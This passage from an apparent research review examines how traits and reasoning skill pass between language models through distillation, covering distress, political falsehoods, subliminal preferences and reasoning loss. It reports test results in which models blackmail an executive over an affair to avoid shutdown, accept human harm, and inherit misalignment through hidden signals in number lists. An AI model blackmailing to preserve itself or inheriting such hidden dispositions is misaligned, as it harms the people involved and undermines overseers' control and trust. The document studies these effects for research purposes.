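Replacement also beat deletion with Gemma-4-12B as the student and with bad financial advice as the training text. Each figure averages three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be due to chance.

Correct answers written by a model also helped when they answered different questions from the bad answers. The rate was 23.1% when Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions. It was 21.8% when a model's answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and home improvement were added instead. People's answers to those same questions gave 26.3%, hardly better than deletion alone. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice showed no clear benefit. A developer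 who finds harmful examples may therefore not need to correct each one, but deleting them without replacing them leaves most of the problem.

Deleting training examples can remove a trait when the trait comes from a few identifiable examples. Epifano describes an earlier test on OLMo 3 in which other researchers removed the SFT documents that seemed most responsible for each of seven behaviours. This worked better than removing random documents only for refusal. That result fits the evidence that refusals depend on particular kinds of prompt. The other behaviours, which included sympathetic phrases and frequent bold type, seem to come with acting as an assistant in general.

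### Distress and blackmail in open models

Outsiders can't retrain Gemini, so Conmy repeated the work with open models in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026) and released the weights and code. He used LoRA to train students on teachers' answers to 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo data, usually for a single pass. The students came from different model families than their teachers. He excluded date doubt early because none of the teachers he considered showed it in his test. Three newer Gemini models he tested as a check didn't show it either, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

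In the distress experiment, the teacher was Gemma-3-27B, one of the most distress-prone models on the repeated-criticism test, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The teacher was three times the student's size but about a year older, and Conmy gives no benchmark scores, so the teacher was not necessarily stronger. Before training, he had another model remove every prompt or answer with even the faintest negative emotion, 1,011 in all. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 for distress, clearly above a control taught by Llama-3.1-70B. Combining several passes of the filter removed nearly twice as many examples but lowered the score only to 0.63.

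The student showed a mild form of the teacher's trait. Most of its distressed replies scored 1 or 2, although a few were stronger, such as "My mind is going around the drain". The student also scored above the control per character of text, so longer answers did not account for the difference.

To test whether Qwen showed distress because it identified as Gemma and had learned in pretraining that Google's models are easily upset, Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models and trained again. The new student no longer identified as Gemma, but it showed just as much distress. A student can therefore take on a teacher's conduct without identifying as the teacher. In the earlier experiment, the Qwen student called itself Claude but did not take on Claude's opinions.

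The result seems to conflict with Engels and Nanda's finding that a student's distress did not depend on its teacher. Both experiments used prompts from the same source, so the prompts do not explain the difference. Gemma-3-27B may have shown more distress than the teachers in the Gemini experiment, and so passed on more. The students also differed, and a teacher can add less distress to a Gemini model that is already prone to it from pretraining.

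The blackmail results are more striking because the student was the larger model. The table gives these results and those for the political falsehoods discussed below, with transfer ratios calculated from them.

| Trait | Teacher | Student | Larger model | Teacher's rate | Student before | Student after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Student | about 100% | 4.7% | 25.8% | 0.22 |
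| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Teacher | about 100% | – | 0–1% | about 0 |
| Blackmail | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.2-3B | Teacher | about 100% | 0% | 3.3% | 0.03 |
| Denying facts about China | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Teacher | 44% | 1% | 35% | 0.79 |

Nemotron has 120 billion weights, about four times as many as its teacher, but it uses only about 12 billion for each token. Without benchmark scores, we can't call it the stronger model. It had also already been trained as an assistant, so the fine-tuning changed an established disposition. The blackmail rate was between 21% and 31% in each of three training runs. Nearly all the increase appeared in a version of the test that explicitly gives the model the goal of serving American interests, a goal that conflicts with the company's plans.

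Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which itself blackmailed in 2.0% of tests, cut the rate to 8.7%. This largely confirms what Engels and Nanda found. It also suggests that the general disruption from fine-tuning caused little of the original rise, since the student trained on the replaced answers saw just as much text from other models.

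The 4% of training answers that came from a model with 9 billion weights thus prevented most of the harm that a larger teacher would otherwise have done to Nemotron, which has 120 billion. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small model to shape a large one. But the small model's answers only limited the damage, and did not make Nemotron better behaved than it was before any of this training, when it blackmailed in only 4.7% of tests.

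### Unwilling or unable

Two smaller students trained on the same teacher's text did not start to blackmail. A student may fail to show a trait because it never acquired it, or because it can't carry out the behaviour. Carrying out this kind of blackmail takes some skill, since the model has to read a set of emails, connect the affair with the planned shutdown, and send a message in its own name. The rate can be split into two factors:

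$$P(\text{blackmail}) = P(\text{notices the opportunity}) \times P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{notices})$$

A weak model can score zero because the first factor is zero, whatever it would do with the opportunity.

Llama-3.2-3B clearly could not handle the test. The training software offered no reasoning format or email tool for this model, so Conmy had to improvise both. In the first version of the test, the student wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters and none as itself. In a stricter version, 28 of its 60 attempts degenerated into gibberish or stray formatting symbols. It once proposed using the affair as leverage, but then trailed off. Conmy attributes the result mainly to the model's size and the unfamiliar task, and does not count it as a case of a model learning the disposition but not acting on it.

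Qwen3.5-9B-Base is harder to interpret. It engaged with the scenario but used the email tool unreliably, as did Nemotron. In one transcript, it filed the emails about the affair under "Personal" to be ignored and sent a colleague a single warning about strategy. Nemotron often considered the affair as possible leverage, even when it decided against using it. Conmy therefore doubts that poor tool use explains the difference. Qwen may have missed the opportunity, or it may have recognized it and had no inclination to use it. Counting how often its reasoning mentions the leverage would help distinguish these explanations.

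Engels and Nanda counted how often each model noticed that it could blackmail someone. The finished OLMo 3 almost never noticed, so its clean record is weak evidence of its disposition. Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's data showed real restraint, since it noticed only slightly less often than the other Gemini students but was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

A weak teacher may appear well behaved on a test only because it can't do the harmful thing, and a stronger student would not have that limitation. The Gemini result suggests that text from weaker teachers can still produce restraint in a more capable student. But the team did not report how often QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 blackmail, so we can't tell whether the student inherited its restraint from them or just saw no training text that encouraged blackmail.

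### Political falsehoods

The last trait Conmy tested was the tendency of some Chinese models to deny events that the Chinese government disputes or censors. Qwen3.5-9B actively denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of 90 questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square and the treatment of the Uyghurs. The student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller and older model that denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers to the OLMo prompts, with everything sensitive about China removed, it denied about 35%.

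The filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples, so the denials must come from Qwen's answers on other subjects or from the training itself. According to Conmy, early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente points to more general political content as a possible source.

The student may instead have become more talkative rather than more pro-Beijing. A base model often rambles or fails to answer, while a student that has learned to answer like an assistant makes more definite claims, and a model with only 3 billion weights will get many of them wrong. Comparing the student with an untrained model can't separate this effect from inheritance, but comparing it with a student trained on an honest model's answers to the same 20,000 prompts could. This trait is also hard to classify as a disposition or a capability, since a model may falsely deny a fact either because it lacks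 the information or because it withholds it.

Answers to targeted questions had a large effect. Conmy added 660 questions about China to the training data, and their answers made up only 3% of it. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to about 5% when Gemma-3-27B did.

By contrast, CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that GPT-OSS-20B showed no sign of the teacher's censorship after training on a DeepSeek model's text about finance. This is a company's own announcement, and one reader objected that text from such a narrow field was unlikely to transfer censorship. GPT-OSS had also already been trained as an assistant, with its own way of answering political questions. So had the large Qwen model that identified as Claude but kept its position on Taiwan. The base version of Llama had no such training, which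 may be why it changed so much.

### Harmful choices with matched teachers

The teachers in these experiments differ in many ways besides the trait of interest. Tang and Yen avoided this problem by making harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers from the same model, so their results are the cleanest evidence that a willingness to cause harm can pass between families. They trained the students only on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, with no harmful requests or refusals.

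The gap between the two Qwen3-32B teachers on ManagerBench was 31.4 percentage points. Two students, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, reproduced most of it.

| Model | Avoids harm: harm-avoiding version | Avoids harm: harm-accepting version | Gap | Share of the teachers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teachers) | 56.3% | 24.9% | 31.4 points | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B (students) | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points | 88% |
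| Granite-4.1-8B (students) | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points | 75% |

The teachers were larger and, judging by their scores, stronger. They answered about 74% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, while these students, after training, scored between 56% and 64% on a held-out set of its science and mathematics questions. The students' MMLU-Pro scores had also improved, so they acquired both a disposition and a capability from the same text. The added caution also made students of the harm-avoiding teacher less willing to take a useful action that risked only damage to property.

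The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap in harm avoidance between these teachers was nearly as large, at 26.8 points, but the Granite students hardly differed from each other. The students made from Ministral-8B, which comes from the same developer as the teachers, kept the expected order with smaller differences. Tang and Yen did not find out why. A clear disposition in the teacher does not guarantee that a student will acquire it, even when both models come from the same company.

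Tang and Yen found that traits can also pass through on-policy distillation, a question Conmy had left open. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios after training on scores from the harm-accepting teacher, compared with 35.8% for the harm-avoiding teacher. The figures for Granite were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are about a third as large as those from training on the teachers' text, though the two experiments used different questions.

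## Reasoning skill

A developer who wants to reshape a strong model with another model's text needs to know whether the student will gain any of the teacher's reasoning skill and whether it will keep its own. Tang and Yen's student models gained skill as well as a disposition, but they learned from stronger teachers. When Mixtral learned from a weaker model, its benchmark scores fell.

### Losing mathematics to everyday chat

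In 2026, researchers measured this loss using training text almost unrelated to the tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune models such as Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B on other models' answers to the everyday Alpaca prompts. They gave each fine-tuned model 200 problems from each of four tests: MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of olympiad problems.

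The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems, although the size of the loss varied widely between pairs of models. Removing the few simple mathematics problems in Alpaca made no difference, so the students had not just copied bad solutions.

The losses grew with the amount of reasoning a problem required, from MMLU questions, which are answered with a single token, to olympiad problems, which take a long chain of steps. Within MATH-500, the students also lost more on the harder problems. A small drop in accuracy at each step can produce this pattern. If training lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 97%, it loses 2 points on a one-step question, but its chance of solving a 30-step problem falls from 74% to 40%. This is true whatever makes the steps less accurate, so the cause can't be identified from this pattern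 alone.

### Why the loss happens

One of the four explanations considered for the loss is that the student imitates a weak teacher. Even everyday answers give some indication of their writer's ability, and a student might predict them better by performing at that level. A weak teacher may make the loss worse, but Qwen students also got worse at mathematics when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. Across all the pairs, students tended to lose more when their teachers were weaker. Yet the fitted line predicts a substantial loss even when teacher and student are equally good, and no loss only when the teacher scores about 13 points higher. Much of the trend came from the Llama models, which were bad at mathematics and also caused unusually large losses as teachers. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.39.

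*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) attributes poor fine-tuning results to a mismatch between the training text and the student's own style. The team had first suspected poor teacher responses, overly simple prompts and leaked test questions. To reduce the mismatch, it had the teacher and student take turns writing each response.

Another explanation is that surprising text forces large, erratic changes to the weights. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity, which is the exponential of the SFT loss:

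$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}$$

A loss of 1.80 gives a perplexity of about 6, so the student is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. The perplexity of the teacher's answers only weakly predicted how much skill a student lost. Students trained on lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-3.1-8B lost much less skill than those trained on the chat answers, even though the lists had a higher perplexity.

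Training might also just add noise to the weights, which should make the student worse in every context. To test this, the researchers trained a student on an even mixture of its own answers and a teacher's, with a system prompt that labelled its own answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. The student reasoned as well as before in mode A and worse in mode B. Because both modes used the same weights, the training could not have damaged the student's reasoning in general.

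The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it uses badly. By style they mean the phrases, notation, order of steps and checks that a model habitually uses to solve problems. Qwen models normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and divide their work with formatting, but they stop doing so after learning from Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers. A model that acquired its skill through reinforcement learning practised only in its own style, so it may reason poorly in another model's.

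Several results support this. When the researchers started a Qwen student's solution with text from the original Qwen model, the student's scores recovered quickly. The same openings helped Llama models much less, so the recovery didn't come just from being given part of the solution. The results with number lists also fit, because the lists contain no reasoning style to imitate. Qwen3-8B and another Qwen3 model can answer with or without written reasoning. Both kept their skill better when the researchers trained them on another model's answers with reasoning switched off, then tested them with it switched on.

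In a further experiment, the training prompts included examples of the teacher's answers, so that the student would learn to write like the teacher only when it saw such examples. The researchers then tested the student without the examples. This method reduced the loss of reasoning skill in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but helped less with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Examples from a model other than the teacher never helped.

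The researchers call each piece of evidence weak but the whole compelling, which seems about right. However, one of their results complicates the explanation. They had models answer prompts in a pirate's voice, then trained them on those answers without the pirate instruction. The models lost little or no skill in mathematics, although they had presumably never practised reasoning like pirates. An odd voice is therefore not enough to cause the loss. The harm may come from imitating how another model works through a problem. A model probably keeps its own approach when it only changes its vocabulary.

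### How much of the skill is still there

After a student lost some of its skill, the researchers trained it on a few chat answers it had written before the first round of fine-tuning. This usually restored its mathematics scores quickly. So few answers, all unrelated to the tests, could hardly teach a model olympiad mathematics, which means most of the skill must have survived.

Repeated attempts give a less tidy picture. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $N$ attempts is

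$$\text{pass@}N = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If training lowers $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 50% to 20%, the gap in success rate is 30 points with one attempt, about 11 points with ten, and practically zero with 64. If $p$ falls to 1%, however, the model still fails all 64 attempts more than half the time. With up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between the original Qwen3-30B and the version trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers narrowed but did not close. So on some problems, the trained version had become very unlikely to find the solution by itself.

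Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored skill in some students but not others, though the researchers suspect that better settings would have helped. They also repeated the main experiment training all the weights, in case LoRA had only covered up the original skills. The Qwen students again recovered completely after training on their own text, but Llama-3.3-70B did not. It had also lost skill in both modes of the labelled test. The researchers suggest that it could not easily distinguish its own answers from those of Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same developer.

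A student can also stop reasoning in writing altogether. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which normally reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers without reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became much shorter. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines the same problem in other small reasoning models. It also measures accuracy on only the responses that still contain valid reasoning, which helps distinguish a student that has stopped reasoning from one that now reasons badly. The Qwen3 models may have avoided this problem because they have a separate mode for answers without reasoning, which could have kept the change from spreading to their reasoning mode.

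### Learning from long worked solutions

Everyday answers show little of how their writer reasons, but a student can gain a great deal from training on long worked solutions. The best-known evidence is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. Its developers used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

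| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 8B, student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

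AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The 32B student did far better than the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the Llama results show that reasoning skill can transfer between model families. The 32B student closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but trailed it by 16 points on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Scientific questions require facts as well as reasoning, and a model that small can store fewer facts.

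Another team later collected solutions, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, to 1.4 million problems and checked the solutions against reference answers or by running code. The team's 32B student outscored DeepSeek's own 32B student on all four of these tests.

These results show that imitation can pass on reasoning, contrary to the 2023 view, but weak students benefit less. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* compared long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B as training data, using the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The smallest Qwen student, with half a billion weights, averaged 14.8 across five tests after training on the long solutions and 19.5 after training on the short ones. The largest averaged 73.0 and 59.3, respectively.

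For that largest student, the short solutions came from an identical model, so training on them served as a control in which the student learned from its own text. It scored almost 14 points higher when it learned from the stronger reasoner instead. Training on long solutions most changed the ranking of tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let". These words are matters of style, but a student that has the skill to use a new reasoning style may solve problems it used to get wrong, for example by writing "wait" and then checking its last step.

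### The length of the reasoning without the performance

In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Kimi-K3's student shows what can happen when a student lacks that skill. The paper trained Qwen3.6-35B on three teachers' answers to the same questions and tested it on CL-bench, which requires a model to apply rules and facts from a long document. Before training, Qwen scored 13.7 and used a median of 3,026 reasoning tokens. The table includes transfer ratios calculated from the scores.

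| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Transfer ratio | Teacher's reasoning, tokens | Student's reasoning, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 0.85 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 0.45 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 0.89 | 7,850 | 7,626 |

Every student ended up reasoning for about as long as its teacher. Kimi-K3 reached the highest score with less than half as much reasoning as Qwen3.8. Kimi-K3's student also reasoned fairly briefly, but did no better than the student of the much weaker GLM-5.2. Kimi-K3's student still gained 6 points from the training, so some skill did transfer, but it did not inherit its teacher's ability to score so high with so few tokens.

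In one task, the model had to play Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell but refuses to discuss anything personal. The user had lost a screw and asked whether Mervin had one at his house. Both teachers passed this task. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, suggested checking the box for a spare, and missed that the question was partly personal. Qwen3.8's student reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one, and noticed this.

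With only three teachers, the effect of length is hard to separate from that of model family. The best student learned from another Qwen model, whose style was probably familiar to it. Further reinforcement learning also easily removed some of the difference between students, after which GLM-5.2's student scored 24.5 and Qwen3.8's scored 24.6. The paper reports no such result for Kimi-K3's student.

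Qwen3.8's student also improved at other kinds of reasoning. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, its score rose from 47.4 to 63.8, about halfway to its teacher's 79.0. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, its score fell from 20.9 to 18.7, although the teacher scored 49.6. The result shows that a student's reasoning can improve without its factual knowledge improving, though the training questions could be answered only from the documents supplied with them, so the training did little to reward learning new facts.

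A more direct way to separate style from skill is to keep a teacher's answers and rewrite the reasoning that leads to them. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a system that rewrites reasoning in the style of Qwen models. At nearly every stage of training, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored higher on two coding tests when it learned from Fable 5's answers with rewritten reasoning than when it learned from the same answers with Fable 5's own reasoning. The system's developers sell the rewriting as a service, so they have an interest in this result. The student's familiarity with Qwen's style can't fully explain the improvement, because the same student did 21 and 35 points worse on the two tests when it learned from the reasoning and answers of Qwen3.8-Max, which belongs to the same family. The rewritten reasoning may have been easier to follow for some other reason.

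### Correct solutions from a weaker teacher

So far, the students that gained skill mostly had stronger teachers. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one. They had Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B solve competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept only the solutions with the right final answer. They then trained Gemma2-27B separately on each model's solutions.

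The two sets cost the same amount of computation to produce. Generating a token takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to the number of weights $P$, so the number of solutions $S$ that each model can write per problem satisfies

$$S_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\,S_{\text{strong}}$$

Here the weaker model could write 30 solutions for every 10 from the stronger one. More attempts can make up for lower accuracy. For example, a model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time has a 79% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts, while a model that solves it 10% of the time has a 65% chance in 10 attempts. In the experiment, the weaker model's set covered 6% more problems and contained more than twice as many distinct correct solutions per problem. Gemma2-27B scored about 4% higher, in relative terms, after training on this set than on its own solutions.

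The advantage depended on the extra attempts. When both models wrote one solution per problem, the student trained on the weaker model's text did worse. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* contains a similar comparison, without drawing attention to it. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 59.3 after training on solutions from an identical model and 53.0 after training on solutions from Qwen2.5-3B. Correct answers alone therefore don't make a weak teacher's solutions as useful for training as the student's own.

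Filtering changes what the student learns from. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the teacher's probability of writing solution $y$ to problem $x$, the filtered text follows

$$q_{\text{filtered}}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{q(\text{correct} \mid x)}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the teacher's overall chance of solving the problem. A teacher that solves a problem one time in twenty can contribute nothing but correct solutions to it. The extra information comes from the answer key, much as the toxicity scorer supplied it when Shimabucoro and colleagues selected LLaMa2-7B's mildest responses.

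The filter checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. In a sample that Bansal and colleagues checked by hand, such solutions were 7 percentage points more common in the weaker model's set. According to a judge model, however, students trained on this set did not make such errors more often than the others. Without any filter, over 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, and the stronger model's text produced slightly better students.

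*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2025) separated the effect of the filter more clearly. The teachers were small Qwen2.5 models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, and the students were larger Qwen2.5 models without that training. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem. The table shows scores on MATH-500.

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | After all solutions | After correct solutions only | After reinforcement learning instead |
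|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | 32.2 | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5B | 59.0 | 62.2 | 70.2 | 76.0 | 80.6 |

The 7B student lost 8 points when fine-tuned on all of the weakest teacher's solutions but gained 9 when fine-tuned on only the correct ones. With the 1.5B teacher, the students improved even without this filtering, and filtering added another 6 to 8 points.

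Yuan and colleagues report how much of the gap between the teacher and the student trained by reinforcement learning their method closes. Training on the 0.5B teacher's unfiltered text closes 41% of this gap, even though it made the student worse. The measure hides this decline because it starts from the teacher's score instead of the student's score before fine-tuning. They also count a 7B teacher of the 14B student as weak because it is smaller, although it scored 77.8 to the student's 62.2.

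The weaker teachers had learned to work through a problem at length, and the students hadn't. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this ability matters more in a teacher than its size or accuracy, and that even partly wrong solutions can help. The gains therefore probably came from students making better use of mathematics they already knew, in a style from their own model family. A current model that has already learned through reinforcement learning to reason has less to gain from such training and could lose its working style.

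A smaller model can also edit a stronger one's solutions. In *Retro-Search* (2025), a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model twenty times its size, revised R1's reasoning by searching for better paths that R1 had not taken. Qwen2.5-32B performed 2.4% better after training on the revised solutions than after training on the originals, and its reasoning was 11% shorter.

### Careful phrases and worse code

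Good reasoning depends partly on dispositions such as checking one's work and admitting doubt. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train these into small models. Larger models wrote 1,085 examples in four stages: a warm first draft, a more rigorous version, a critique and a final synthesis. At first, Qwen3-0.6B seemed to improve by 15 points on HumanEval and 34 points on a test of how well it handled uncertainty.

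The student's apparent gains on the coding and uncertainty tests came from flaws in the tests. The coding test had cut off answers after 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the student 28.0%. The judge in the uncertainty test had given the student credit for hedging whether or not the hedge was appropriate. Under equal conditions, the original scored 12.39 out of 25 and the student 12.07. The student had also learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but when told that an answer was wrong, it corrected itself in 7.5% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the original. The differences in uncertainty and self-correction are small, but neither shows the intended improvement.

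Qwen3-1.7B lost even more, falling from 83.5% to 67.7% on a coding test. Sadasivan traced this to the training text, which was 89% essays. When asked for code, the student wrote essays about code. Better examples might have prevented this part of the failure.

The same approach also failed on French cooking, where essays are a suitable format. After training, Gemma 4 E2B included 37.9% of the required facts in its answers, down from 45.2%, although the training text was factually correct. According to Sadasivan, the training mostly reinforced the style because the style was the same in every example while the facts differed. The students all had at most about 2.3 billion weights, and the teachers were all far larger, so a stronger student might keep more of its skill.

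Sadasivan's measurements of the original Gemma model suggest another reason the hedging did not help. The model sounded confident about as often in its wrong answers (38 of 42) as in its mostly correct ones (53 of 58). To hedge in the right places, it would first have to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

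## What in the text carries a trait

Tang and Yen's student models became more or less willing to risk human harm after training only on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, so something in those answers must have carried the trait. The text may contain statistical traces that only a near-copy of the teacher can pick up. The trait may instead sit in a small number of tokens, where a careful teacher's wording differs from a careless one's. Or the student may learn what kind of character would write such text and take on that character's other habits. These explanations make different predictions about whether a trait can pass between unrelated models and whether dispositions pass more easily than capabilities.

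### Preferences hidden in number lists

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a system prompt (instructions given before a conversation) to love owls, then had it continue number lists such as "(285, 574, 384, …)". They kept only answers in a strict numerical format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy preferred owls much more strongly than the original model did, and more strongly than a control trained on numbers the model had written without the prompt.

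The method also worked for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote program code or step-by-step mathematics instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher's numbers made the student misaligned even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither the team nor the language models it used as classifiers could reliably find the trait in the text.

The trait usually failed to pass to a different model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed it to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had carried a message that didn't depend on the model, Qwen2.5 should have learned it too. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both came from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that transmission requires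 the same or "behaviourally matched" base models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit for students that train on their own text and receive only scores from a judge model. The students picked up the judge's hidden preference, but not detectably when the judge came from a different base model.

### The theorem for matched weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why matched weights matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step of size $\varepsilon$ that strengthens some trait by lowering a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$:

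$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\delta, \qquad \delta = -\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$$

Choose any input $x$. The matrix $J$ records how much each of the model's outputs on $x$ changes when each weight changes, starting from $\theta_0$. The teacher's step has shifted its outputs by approximately $\varepsilon J\delta$. The student, still at $\theta_0$, now takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights change by

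$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{\top}(\varepsilon J\delta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by the teacher's direction shows whether the student moved the same way:

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's step $\delta$. Because $\delta$ is the direction that lowers the trait loss, imitating the teacher can't raise that loss, to a first approximation. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers.

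Suppose a model has two weights, and its only output is the first weight minus twice the second. The teacher's step adds 3 to the first weight and 1 to the second, so its output rises by 1. To raise its output, the student increases its first weight by 1 and lowers its second by 2. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the two steps still point in broadly the same direction, because their dot product is positive (3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1).

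*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result and adds that the agreement weakens when the student imitates only a few outputs. When the student learns from sampled text instead of full outputs, the inequality holds only on average.

This guarantee is modest even when the starting weights are identical. The product can be too small to notice, or zero if the input contains no information about the teacher's change. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further from that point gives a clearer signal at first, but practical training may recover a smaller share of its change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the agreement lasted over many steps in a small classifier of handwritten digits.

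The theorem also doesn't fully account for what happens in language models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Students picked up the trait when trained with LoRA and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They did not pick it up under plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, even when they fitted the text about as well. They also did not pick it up when all the weights were trained. The paper's explanation is that a trait in the teacher acts like a fixed vector added to its internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector.

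Between families, the argument breaks down. The student now has its own matrix $J_S$ and its own outputs $f_S$, so its step towards the teacher's outputs $f_T$ is

$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,J_S^{\top}(f_T - f_S)$$

The bracket contains every difference between the two models, and the trait may be a tiny part of it. $J_S$ also doesn't combine with the teacher's $J$ to form a square. The two models' weights have different functions and may differ in number, so the directions of their steps can't be meaningfully compared. The theorem doesn't rule out transfer between model families, but it gives no reason to expect any.

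### Where two teachers choose different tokens

A divergence token is a position in a response where two teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises results from Schrodi and colleagues, who masked these tokens so that they did not count towards the student's loss. This mostly removed the transfer through number lists.

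In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested which tokens carry a teacher's preference, using Qwen3-4B as both teacher and student. Training on only the 12% of tokens where the teachers' predictions diverged passed on 1.17 times as much of the preference as training on all the tokens. When they masked those tokens instead, training passed on 0.14 times as much as it did with all the tokens.

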